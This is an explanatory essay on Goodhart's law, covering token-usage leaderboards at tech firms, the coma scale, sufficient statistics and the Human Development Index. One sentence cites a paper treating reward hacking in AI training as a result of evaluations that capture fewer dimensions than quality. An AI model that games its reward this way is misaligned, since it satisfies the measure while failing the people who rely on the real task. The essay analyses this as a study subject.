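# Goodhart's law and what single performance indicators leave out

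## What does Goodhart's law say?

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described the breakdown of a statistical relation on which British monetary policy depended. Others have since applied it to exam grades, hospital statistics, citation counts and the scores that engineers use to train AI systems.

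In a recent case, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that a Meta employee had built a ranking of the company's staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the units of text that an AI model processes, each about four characters long. The ranking covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some employees left AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) working for hours to raise their totals. The ranking came down two days after the report. In May the Financial Times described similar behaviour at Amazon, where staff ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

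Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked people at several of these companies how they inflated their AI use. An engineer at Microsoft said he asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, even though this was ten times slower. He also had it build prototypes of features he never meant to work on, then threw them away, and gave it jobs he knew he could do faster by hand. At Salesforce, engineers could see a minimum expected spend, about $170 a month across two coding tools, and what any colleague had spent. Many worked out the average and used enough tokens to end up slightly above it. These accounts from a few anonymous engineers explain how the inflation works, but they don't establish how common it is.

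The case contains the four elements that any discussion of the law needs. The *property* (G) is what someone cares about, here useful software work. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* reports that Amazon would rather measure "long-term outcomes", a phrase that can serve as the property's name. The *indicator* (M) is the single number used in place of the property, here the token count. An indicator becomes a *target* when rewards, penalties or choices depend on it. A *discarded dimension* is any feature of the situation that can change while the indicator stays the same. The token count discards whether the task needed doing, whether the code worked and whether anyone used it. For example, the Microsoft engineer's prototypes used as many tokens as real ones would have.

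An indicator can become a target without anyone announcing it. Amazon told its employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several of them told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway. An Amazon spokesperson described the leaderboard as an informal tracker made by a group of employees and said it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to the Miami Herald. That may well be true, but an engineer who worries about his job and sees his name on a list responds to the consequence he expects.

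To judge whether an indicator has stopped tracking a property, we also need to know which property it was meant to track. A long-serving engineer at Meta suggested to Gergely that the real aim was heavier use, since every session leaves a record on which Meta could train its next coding model. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, the throwaway work that Meta engineers saw at the top of the ranking was only partly a failure, because it supplied the volume of records Meta wanted, whatever their quality.

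### Goodhart's observation of 1975

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, and made his remark in an article about the problems of managing money in the United Kingdom. British economists had estimated equations that linked a money aggregate (a total such as all the notes, coins and bank deposits in the country) to national income and interest rates. The equations fitted the past data well. It therefore seemed that the Bank could decide how fast money should grow, use the equations to find the interest rate that would produce that growth, and expect income and prices to follow.

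In 1971 the Bank of England gave up its ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Broad money then grew much faster than equations based on earlier data implied, partly because banks, now free to compete, bid hard for large deposits. Sometimes a big company could borrow from its bank at one rate and deposit the money elsewhere at a higher one. Each round trip added to the measured money stock and earned the company a small margin, but it didn't fund any equipment or hiring. The earlier data included little of this behaviour because the old rules gave little reason for it.

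Goodhart drew a general conclusion. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." A *statistical regularity* is a pattern in past data: when this variable was high, that one was usually high too. No law of nature holds such a pattern in place. It is a by-product of what banks, firms and households happened to do under the rules and prices of the time. *Control* means that someone stops merely watching one of the variables and starts to act on it, or to set policy by it, in order to move the other. Acting on it changes the rules and prices, people adjust, and the pattern that their earlier conduct produced has no particular reason to survive. (Robert Lucas made a closely related criticism of economic models in 1976.)

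Critics used Goodhart's remark against the Thatcher government, which tried to run monetary policy by setting targets for broad and narrow money. The economist Jón Daníelsson later restated it without Goodhart's qualifier "will tend to", as "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". He added a corollary for finance, that a risk model breaks down once regulators rely on it. Goodhart's wording is easier to defend, since a single relationship that still held after being used for policy would refute Daníelsson's.

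### How the wording changed

Others had much the same idea before 1975. From 1969 on, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, published versions of what people now call Campbell's law, and Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell probably came first. Campbell held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". His full law adds that the indicator will also distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. These are separate harms, and the token counts illustrate both. The indicator is corrupted because a manager who reads the dashboard learns less about who is doing good work. The activity is distorted too, since the engineer who waits ten times longer for an answer he could have looked up does worse work than before. An employer could suffer the first harm without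 the second if, for instance, staff falsified the count and otherwise worked as usual.

In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), Jerome Ravetz discussed how people game systems when the goals of a task are complex, sophisticated or subtle. A skilled person can then satisfy the formal requirements while pursuing his own ends at the expense of the task. Ravetz did not formulate a law, but he identified a condition that is missing from the later slogans. The problem is worst when the goal is hard to specify, because the gap between the requirement and the task is then widest and hardest for an outsider to see.

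The popular wording of Goodhart's law dates from the 1990s and is Marilyn Strathern's, though most people attribute it to Goodhart. In a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin gave his reading of the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern, an anthropologist, took the idea from Hoskin and gave it the now familiar wording a year later, in an article on the auditing of British universities.

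Goodhart's claim is about a relation between variables, whereas the popular sentence is about a single measure and leaves out what that measure is good for. In Goodhart's case, statisticians could count the money stock as accurately in 1973 as in 1970, but the inference from money to income failed. Similarly, a token count is still an accurate count of tokens after everyone has started to inflate it. To make the popular sentence precise, one has to specify the other variable that the measure is no longer a good guide to.

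The mechanism in the original case also differs from the popular version, in which people know about a target and cheat to reach it. The companies that borrowed and redeposited money in the early 1970s did so to earn the interest margin. They were not trying to raise the money supply, and nobody rewarded them for raising it. Goodhart's regularity collapsed without gaming in the ordinary sense, so an account of the law that rests entirely on cheating would not cover the case that gave the law its name.

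In her own example, Strathern observed that the more a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree, the second-highest grade in British universities) becomes the expected result, the less it helps to tell students apart. Suppose every student responds by working harder and honestly earns the grade. It still no longer distinguishes between them, because they all have the same one. The target may have improved learning while making the grade useless for ranking. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the aim was to educate students or to rank them.

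### Correlation

By the autumn of 2026, Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) set out in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terkowitz called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and warned that turning them into targets could drive up costs. He also wrote that such metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter". These claims can both be true.

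Two quantities correlate in a group when members with more of one tend to have more of the other. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r. It is calculated by multiplying each member's difference from the group's average M by its difference from the group's average G, averaging these products over the group, and dividing by the standard deviation of M times the standard deviation of G. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when the two quantities rise together almost in a straight line, 0 when there is no linear tendency, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

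Five imaginary engineers each use between 1 and 5 million tokens a week. After a new leaderboard ranks them by token use, the two lowest each add 5 million tokens of pointless work, but nobody's useful output changes.

| Engineer | Useful changes per week (G) | Tokens before, millions (M) | Tokens after, millions (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
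| E | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with G | | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The first coefficient correctly described these five people while they had no reason to inflate their counts, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to the week after. A correlation describes a population under given conditions, and applying it under other conditions requires some further reason to think that what produced it is still at work. Terkowitz's "correlate well" is the company's claim about its own staff, and even if it is accurate, Amazon could not use it to predict what would happen if promotions depended on the number.

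Osmonbekov reports that Terkowitz advised managers to look at the people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use on their teams, and to check whether the heavy users' output was rising to match. This is sensible, because a coefficient for the whole group can be high even when the relation between use and output fails at the top end, where a leaderboard directs attention.

### Selecting, rewarding and intervening

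People do three different things with an indicator, and what can go wrong depends on which of them they are doing.

A manager can use a measure to *select* people, looking at numbers that already exist and picking out those with the highest, to promote them or learn from them. If nobody knew the selection was coming, nobody has changed their behaviour in response, and the scores are as reliable as they were before. The choice can still disappoint, because some people score highly for reasons unrelated to good work. Shopify, which built a token leaderboard in 2025, treated a high score as a reason to look further. Gergely reports that its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were doing with the money and came to think that cost per token was more informative than total spending. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to avoid encouraging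 competition.

They may use it to *reward* or punish people, as with Salesforce's minimum spend and Meta's titles. The people being scored then have a reason to raise their scores, and they will look for the easiest way to do it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that "you get the behavior that you create the incentive for". He also pointed out that most people will not try a new tool unless something pushes them, which is the case for having such an incentive.

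Or they may *intervene* on it, changing the indicator directly and expecting the property to follow. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has proposed giving each engineer an annual token budget worth perhaps half of base pay, so that engineers could be "amplified 10 times", as Munis reports. This assumes that tokens cause output. The evidence offered is mostly correlation. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Perhaps the tokens caused this, or perhaps an exceptional engineer finds more good uses for them and an average one with the same budget would get much less. An intervention can fail even when no one is trying to game the indicator. For example, warming a thermometer in your hand raises the reading but does not warm the room.

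David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since divided the law into four variants along partly similar lines. In practice, the uses overlap. Microsoft put up its token dashboard in January 2026 to raise use directly by encouraging people to experiment with language models. Managers who check it to see who is keeping up are using it to select, and the engineer who has the AI read him the documentation is already acting as if his pay depended on it.

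## What does an indicator leave out?

Ambulance crews and emergency doctors use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which dates from 1974, to describe how conscious a patient is. They grade eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, and often add the grades into a total. The total runs from 3, for someone who doesn't respond at all, to 15, for someone fully awake. There are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations of grades but only 13 totals, and every total except 3 and 15 can come from several combinations.

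A patient can score a total of 4 on the Glasgow Coma Scale in three ways, and a doctor who sees only the total cannot tell which one applies. *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score* (2003), which compared the total with its parts in 204,181 trauma records, gives a survival rate for each. The rate was 52% for patients whose only response was to straighten a limb, 73% for those who only made sounds, and 81% for those who only opened their eyes in response to pain.

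### Level sets

An indicator is a function that takes a situation described by many dimensions and returns one number. The *level set* of a score is the set of all situations that receive it. On the coma scale, the level set of 4 has three members, the level set of 9 has eighteen, and the level sets of 3 and 15 have one each.

When the dimensions vary continuously, a level set usually has infinitely many members, so it makes more sense to count its dimensions. On a map, for example, position has two dimensions and altitude is the indicator. The points at 500 metres form a contour line, which has one dimension. With three dimensions the level set is normally a surface, and with n dimensions it normally has n − 1, because one equation normally fixes one unknown. You can choose n − 1 of the attributes freely, within limits, and then adjust the last one to reach the required score.

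If a school's score depends on 100 features of its teaching, the school can therefore change in 99 independent ways while the score stays where it is. Publishing more indicators shrinks this freedom only slowly, since k independent indicators leave n − k dimensions open. (In AI training, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take it as an axiom that evaluation projects quality onto fewer dimensions than it has.)

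The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as the summit of a hill, where the contour line shrinks to a point, and a plateau, where it widens into an area. A pass mark produces almost nothing but plateau, because everyone above it gets the same result however much they differ. The mathematician Arthur Sard proved that, for a smooth enough indicator, the scores at which these exceptions occur have a total length of zero, but most people can still be on a single plateau.

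### Counting the loss

When an attribute comes in grades, we can measure in bits how much information a score discards. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

Suppose a situation has ten attributes, each with ten levels from 0 to 9. There are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible states, and identifying the actual one takes 33.2 bits. The sum of the ten levels lies between 0 and 90, so it has 91 possible values and carries at most log₂ 91 = 6.5 bits, which leaves out at least 26.7 bits.

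If all 10 billion states are equally likely, the sum carries about 5.2 bits. It would carry the full 6.5 only if all 91 values were equally common, but middling sums are far more common than extreme ones. The most common sum is 45. *The Lucky Tickets Problem* (Critzer, 2010), an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, reports that 432,457,640 states produce it. Someone who learns that the sum is 45 still needs 28.7 bits to find the state, but needs none if the sum is 0 or 90, because only one state produces each.

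How much information a score loses therefore depends on how the cases are distributed across the possible scores. *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* (Mateen, Horton and Playford, 2022) studied 321,203 trauma cases from England and Wales. About 85% had a total of 3 or 15, from which anyone can work out all three sub-scale grades. Adding the grades together lost information only about the other 48,417 cases.

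An indicator loses information when its rule gives the same number to different situations, as adding and averaging do. A single number can avoid this loss. For example, ten single-digit grades written side by side make one ten-digit number from which all ten grades can be read. But that number is a poor indicator, because ranking people by it means ranking them by the first grade and using the others only to break ties.

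The figure of 33.2 bits also assumes that every combination of levels is equally likely, but real attributes tend to be correlated. If all ten were always at the same level, only ten states would occur, and the sum would identify each of them. A bit count also treats all differences as equally important, which is a more serious limitation for Goodhart's law. One bit about whether a patient is breathing counts the same as one bit about whether his surname has an even number of letters. Whether the missing bits matter depends on the property.

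### A worked example

A school might want its pupils to learn reading (x₁), mathematics (x₂) and science (x₃), and care about the three equally. The property is then G = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. If the exam gives reading double weight, mathematics single weight and science none, the indicator is M = 2x₁ + x₂.

If a pupil gains one point in reading and loses two in mathematics, a step of (1, −2, 0), the exam score M changes by 2 − 2 = 0 while G falls by 1. If another pupil gains one point in science, a step of (0, 0, 1), M again stays the same but G rises by 1. Both pupils have moved within a level set of M.

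To find the largest change in G that leaves M unchanged, we need the *gradient* of each function, which is the list of rates at which the function rises with each dimension. These rates are the function's weights, so the gradient is (1, 1, 1) for G and (2, 1, 0) for M. A step leaves M unchanged exactly when it is at right angles to M's gradient, just as a hiker who stays at one altitude walks at right angles to the steepest way up. So we split G's gradient into a part along M's gradient and a part at right angles to it.

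Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding gives 1×2 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 3. Multiplying M's gradient by itself in the same way gives 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The part of G's gradient along M's is therefore 3/5 × (2, 1, 0) = (1.2, 0.6, 0). Subtracting this from (1, 1, 1) leaves (−0.2, 0.4, 1), the part that M does not measure. Its length is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 1) ≈ 1.10, so a step of length one can raise or lower G by up to 1.10 without changing the score.

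| Step in reading, mathematics, science | Length of step | Change in M | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 0) | 2.24 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (−0.183, 0.365, 0.913), the largest unseen gain | 1 | 0 | +1.10 |
| (0.894, 0.447, 0), the steepest way up M | 1 | +2.24 | +1.34 |
| (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), the steepest way up G | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 3 / (√3 × √5) = 0.77, where 1 would mean that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. If the three marks were uncorrelated across pupils and equally spread out, 0.77 would also be the correlation between M and G, which many people would consider high. Yet a step that leaves M unchanged can still change G by up to 63% of the largest change that any step of the same length could produce.

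Science accounts for most of what the exam misses. The rest, the entries −0.2 and 0.4, comes from reading and mathematics, which the exam tests but weights in the wrong proportion. If the school adds science with a weight of 1, so that M = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the length of the missing part falls from 1.10 to 0.58. It doesn't reach zero, because a pupil can still trade two points of mathematics for one of reading without changing the score. The missing part would disappear only if the exam's weights were in the same proportion as the property's.

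These lengths depend on the units, because we count a point of reading and a point of science as equally large when we define a step of length one. If the school marked science out of 1,000 instead of 100, both the 1.10 and the 0.77 would change. But some pupils would still have equal scores and unequal learning in any units. If the functions are curved, the gradients vary from point to point, and the same calculation works at each point with the gradients there.

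### Harmless and harmful loss

Every useful indicator leaves something out, and usually that's why people want it. A supermarket total leaves out the order in which the cashier scanned the items, but the customer owes the same amount in any order. An indicator can safely leave out anything that doesn't affect the property it is meant to measure.

The loss is harmless if situations with the same value of the indicator M always have the same value of the property G, since G can then be calculated from M; otherwise, it is harmful. The same indicator can therefore be adequate for one property and poor for another.

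Leaving eyes and speech out of the coma scale barely weakens its prediction of survival. *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score* also tested how well the movement grade predicts survival by itself. When one patient who survived and one who died are picked at random, the survivor has the higher total 89% of the time and the higher movement grade 87% of the time, counting ties as half. The paper recommended replacing the total with the movement grade in models that predict outcomes. Doctors can also grade the movement of patients who have a breathing tube and cannot speak.

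That result is an average over all the patients in the data. Reith, Lingsma and Gabbe (2017), in *Differential effects of the Glasgow Coma Scale Score and its components*, separated 54,069 patients with brain injuries by severity. Movement was the best guide among the severely injured, but speech was better among the mildly injured. Of the patients with a total of 14, 73% had lost their one point on speech, typically because they were disoriented. A doctor who recorded only the movement grade would give such a patient the same 6 as someone fully alert.

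All 120 combinations occurred in these data, including some that seem clinically impossible. Patients with the same total but different combinations died at different rates at every total from 4 to 14 except 6 and 7, where the differences were not statistically significant. This is probably because most patients with such low totals barely open their eyes or speak, so the total mainly reflects movement and the combinations vary less.

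Mateen and colleagues merged grades that did not work as separate steps, such as opening the eyes to sound and opening them to pain, which reduced the 120 combinations to 48. Despite this loss of detail, predictions of death within 30 days were on average as accurate as before, although for roughly 3% to 5% of patients, depending on the model, the predicted risk moved by more than 2.5 percentage points. They tested only predictions of death. The distinctions they removed might still help predict how disabled survivors will be, in which case the same merger would make those predictions worse.

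### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians call a summary "sufficient" if it discards only what doesn't matter for the estimate. Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1920. Suppose you toss a coin ten times to estimate p, its probability of landing heads, and write down only the number of heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences of results but only 11 possible counts.

Suppose seven of the ten tosses were heads. Seven heads and three tails can occur in 120 different orders, each with the same probability, p⁷(1 − p)³. Once you know there were seven heads, each order therefore has a probability of 1/120, whatever p is, so knowing the order adds no information about p.

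The number of heads is a *sufficient statistic* for p. A summary T of data X is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once T is known, the probability of each possible value of X no longer depends on that quantity. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shorten this to "Know T, can forget X".

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question and on assumptions about how the data arose. If the seven heads all came before the three tails, and you suspect that someone swapped the coin halfway through, you also need the order of the tosses. For measurements that follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is sufficient for estimating the centre. But for numbers drawn evenly from between zero and an unknown maximum, the largest observation is sufficient for estimating the maximum, and keeping only the average would lose useful information.

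Mateen and colleagues in effect tested whether the coma scale's total is sufficient in this sense. They used the Rasch model, which assumes that each response depends only on the patient's level of consciousness and how demanding the response is. If the model holds, the total is a sufficient statistic for that level, so the separate grades add no information about it. The data fitted the model badly. Very large samples can make trivial misfits look significant, so the researchers repeated the test on random samples of about 500 patients and again found a poor fit. Part of the misfit may come from inconsistent grading, since paramedics and doctors differ in how well they apply the scale. Still, the data don't support treating the total as a full substitute for its parts.

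### The data-processing inequality

A related result concerns what can be done with a score afterwards. *Mutual information*, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Let X be the full description of a situation and M a score that someone calculates from X alone. Then the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(G; M) ≤ I(G; X)

The score M can't contain more information about the property G than the description it came from does. Lecture slides by Xie use this inequality to introduce sufficient statistics. According to a theorem in the MIT notes, M is sufficient for G exactly when it contains as much information about G as the description does, for every way of assigning probabilities to the values of G in advance. Any difference between the two amounts is information about G that the score has lost.

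The inequality also applies to anything calculated from the score. An education ministry can turn exam scores into percentiles, star ratings or league tables, and none of these can contain more information about learning than the scores did. Percentiles may be easier to read, but they cannot show which of two pupils with equal marks knows more science. Someone would have to find that out from the pupils or from records that were not used to calculate the score.

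The Injury Severity Score, another scale from emergency medicine, shows that an indicator can correlate with an outcome and still leave out information about it. Doctors grade a patient's injuries and add the squares of the three highest grades. Grades of 5, 3 and 0 give 25 + 9 + 0 = 34, and grades of 4, 3 and 3 give 16 + 9 + 9 = 34. In the data used to support the score when it was introduced, 59% of patients with the first pattern died, compared with 43% of those with the second.

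*The injury severity score* compares this rule with adding the cubes instead, which gives 152 for the first pattern and 118 for the second. Across the twelve injury patterns in the data, both rules have a correlation of 0.92 with the death rate. But their mutual information with the death rate is 0.55 for squares and 0.71 for cubes, on a scale where the death rate scores 1 with itself. The sum of cubes is different for all twelve patterns, so anyone could work out the sum of squares from it, but not the reverse. The correlation coefficient doesn't reflect this because it measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Twelve patterns from one set of patients are too few to show that cubes would work better elsewhere.

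A doctor with several patients arriving at once may decide better with one number than with three. The inequality concerns the information available to an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, so it doesn't imply that people should always use the fuller description. Reith and colleagues report that Graham Teasdale, who helped devise the coma scale, and his colleagues have recommended a compromise in which doctors use the three grades when treating an individual and keep the total for summarising groups.

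### What can change and what will

Level sets and gradients describe which changes would leave the score the same, but not whether any of those changes will happen. An essay on the law, *Constructing Goodhart*, illustrates the difference with an old story about a Soviet nail factory. The planners judged the factory by how many nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

In the essay's simplified version, the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. If the manager uses the number only to decide how many machines to order, it is a good guide, because more machines affect the value only by producing more nails. But if he also uses it to choose the mould, he can raise the count by making each nail smaller, and the count is no longer a good guide. In both cases the same count could stand for useful nails or useless ones, but only the choice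 of mould lets him replace useful nails with useless ones.

The starting point matters too. If the factory's mould makes nails that are far too big, a smaller mould increases their number and improves their size. A manager who chases the count then does the right thing, even though the count doesn't measure size.

Likewise, the school's exam score would stay the same if its pupils stopped learning science. Whether they stop depends on the timetable, on what the teachers care about and on what happens to schools with low scores, so we cannot work it out from the weights 2, 1 and 0.

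## What is lost when several measures are combined into one score?

A *composite score* is a single number computed from several measures. Whoever chooses the weights also decides how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another. In the school exam, the weights of 2, 1 and 0 set how many points of mathematics make up for a lost point of reading. Newspapers publish composite scores for universities, and governments publish them for hospitals. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, cites a review that found more than 160 of them.

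### How to build a composite

When the builder of a combined score chooses the measures, dimensions that are hard to measure tend to be left out, and overlapping measures can give one dimension too much influence. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. If both are included with equal weights, whatever they have in common counts twice. But it isn't obvious that the builder should drop one, since having a website involves more than having an internet connection.

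Nobody can add years of life to dollars of income, so the builder next puts the measures on a common scale. A usual method is to subtract the lowest value and divide by the gap between the lowest and the highest, which gives a number from 0 to 1. The choice of lowest and highest values affects how much a real difference counts. If the scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, one year adds 1/65. If the builder raises the bottom to 40, the same year adds 1/45, or 44% more, even though the weights are the same.

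Most composite scores give their measures equal weights, sometimes because the people who build them know too little, or agree too little, to justify anything else. The OECD handbook treats all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements, whatever method produces them.

Finally, the builder combines the results. An *arithmetic mean* adds the measures and divides by their number, so a gain on one offsets a loss on another at a constant rate. A *geometric mean* multiplies n measures together and takes the nth root. Uneven results lower the score, and a zero on any one measure makes it zero.

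As with the coma scale, similar totals can hide very different component scores. The handbook's example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite on which Finland had a total of 74 and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment in science and engineering, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 36 for enrolment.

### Three universities

Suppose three universities have marks out of 100 for teaching and for research.

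| University | Teaching | Research | Equal weights | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 66 | 54 | 52 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 66 | 52 |

Under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, A, B and C tie. If teaching gets a weight of 0.6, A comes first and C last, and if research gets that weight, the order reverses. No weights in an arithmetic mean can put B alone in first place, because its marks lie exactly halfway between those of A and C. A geometric mean puts B first unless one of the weights exceeds 0.63.

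The ranking therefore depends on the formula, because in any pair of these universities one is better at teaching and the other at research. A fourth university with 70 for each would beat B under any formula that rewards higher marks, but its place relative to A and C would still depend on the formula.

Rescaling can change the order too. Suppose the builder sets the worst mark in each subject to 0 and the best to 1, then averages the two. A, B and C tie at 0.5. A weak university then joins, with 10 for teaching and 30 for research. The teaching scale now starts at 10, so each point of teaching counts for less, and the averages become 0.50 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.63 for C. C now leads, though their marks haven't changed. Builders can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance.

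### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in a composite score determine how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another, though people usually read them as statements of importance. With weights of 0.6 for teaching and 0.4 for research, a university that loses one point in teaching and gains 1.5 in research keeps the same total, so the score doesn't show the change.

This rate is the same for every university in an arithmetic mean, but in a geometric mean it depends on the university's current scores. In a geometric mean with equal weights, one more point of research makes up for losing three points of teaching at A, one point at B and a third of a point at C. The OECD handbook notes that a geometric mean therefore gives a country more reason to improve a weak area, though countries with low scores would prefer an arithmetic mean.

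An index builder who thinks that no economic gain makes up for damage to the environment should use neither mean. The handbook describes other methods, which rank countries without letting one dimension compensate for another. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) makes the more general point that combining several goals into one objective for optimisation typically requires someone to weigh their relative importance.

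### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the index is calculated, using Benin as a worked example.

| Dimension | Benin in 2023 | Ends of the scale | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
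| Health | Life expectancy of 60.8 years | 20 and 85 | 0.628 |
| Education | 10.4 years of schooling expected for children | 0 and 18 | 0.396 (average of the two) |
| | 3.2 years completed by the average adult | 0 and 15 | |
| Income | $3,806 per person | $100 and $75,000, in logarithms | 0.550 |

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three rescaled values, (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515. Taking the logarithm of income makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before.

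The HDI formula sets the exchange rates between health, income and schooling. One more year of life expectancy raises Benin's health value by 1/40.8, or about 2.5%. To keep the HDI unchanged, the income value has to fall by the same percentage, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 9% of income, or $340 per person. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) lists Romania's life expectancy as 75.9 years and its income as $39,374, so the same calculation gives about $4,200 there. An extra year of schooling for the average adult in Benin would more than offset a three-year drop in life expectancy, raising the HDI slightly.

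Until 2010 the HDI was an arithmetic mean. With that formula and today's scales, a year of life in every country would be worth about 10% of that country's average income. UNDP switched to the geometric mean because it no longer wanted to treat the three dimensions as perfect substitutes.

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that the new formula valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. If Zimbabwe had gained 52 cents of income per person and lost a year of life expectancy, its HDI would have risen. The formula now valued a year of life more than 17,000 times as highly in the richest country as in the poorest, though income was only 460 times as high. In all but eight of 169 countries, the geometric mean gave longevity a lower value than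 the arithmetic mean would have.

Zimbabwe's figure is so low partly because of the rescaling. In 2010 the income scale started at $163 and Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so its rescaled income was close to zero. Because the formula multiplies the dimensions, a few extra cents matter more when they raise a value near zero by a large percentage. Had the scale started at $100, as it does now, the year of life would have been worth about $3.70, which is still very little.

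Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the HDI, defended its new formula in *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before, which the old formula ruled out. He said the HDI measures *capabilities*, the conditions people have for leading a life they find worthwhile, and denied that it measures welfare or puts a price on longevity. He expected a wide gap between rich and poor countries because income adds a great deal to capabilities when people lack food and shelter and almost nothing when they are rich.

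Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent, because if the trade-offs don't matter, the old index can't be faulted for having the wrong ones. He also pointed to an index by Satya Chakravarty that makes the dimensions imperfect substitutes without such extreme values. Rodríguez's argument justifies a gap, but not one of this size, because the size depends heavily on where the income scale starts, and the idea of capabilities gives no reason to start it at $163.

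*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds the trade-offs in Chakravarty's index more sensible than those in the HDI, but its rankings less sensible. The choice of formula may not matter much for ranking countries. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the rival formulas largely agree, probably because countries with long lives also tend to have more schooling and more income. The trade-offs matter more to a government that is choosing between a clinic and a road and wants to know which counts as development.

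The HDI also leaves out how health, schooling and income are spread within a country, since it starts from national averages. Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) reports that India's HDI rose from 0.699 to 0.700, moving it from UNDP's "medium" category into "high". Under the 2025 formula, a gain of less than three months in life expectancy would be enough to produce that rise. UNDP's adjustment for inequality lowers India's figure to 0.490. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026) reports that the global HDI also rose by 0.001, while the number of people in multidimensional poverty (several serious deprivations at once) increased for the first time since 2010.

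### Commensuration

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the term *commensuration* for making unlike things comparable through a common number (*Commensuration as a Social Process*, 1998). Putting years of life and dollars on one scale is an example. Commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount. Having less to consider makes decisions easier, but it also makes it easy to leave anything without a number out of the discussion.

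Some people refuse to trade certain things at any price. Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. Many residents refused to discuss a price for the land, because they thought that a people willing to sell it would no longer be Yavapai. Giving the land a very high price in an analysis would still leave out their view that it shouldn't have one.

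However, people sometimes have to choose between two things even if they refuse to compare them. A minister who funds ambulances and nurseries from one budget trades one against the other whether or not she writes down a rate. If she does, other people can check it and object. Ravallion could calculate his 51 cents only because UNDP publishes its formula.

This defence of composites works best when readers can see the exchange rates between the measures. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, doubted that most users would notice how far the new formula had reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries. Builders could address this by printing a few of these rates next to the ranking. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, make the more practical argument that composites simplify reality but give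 a general audience something it can follow and help to focus policy debates.

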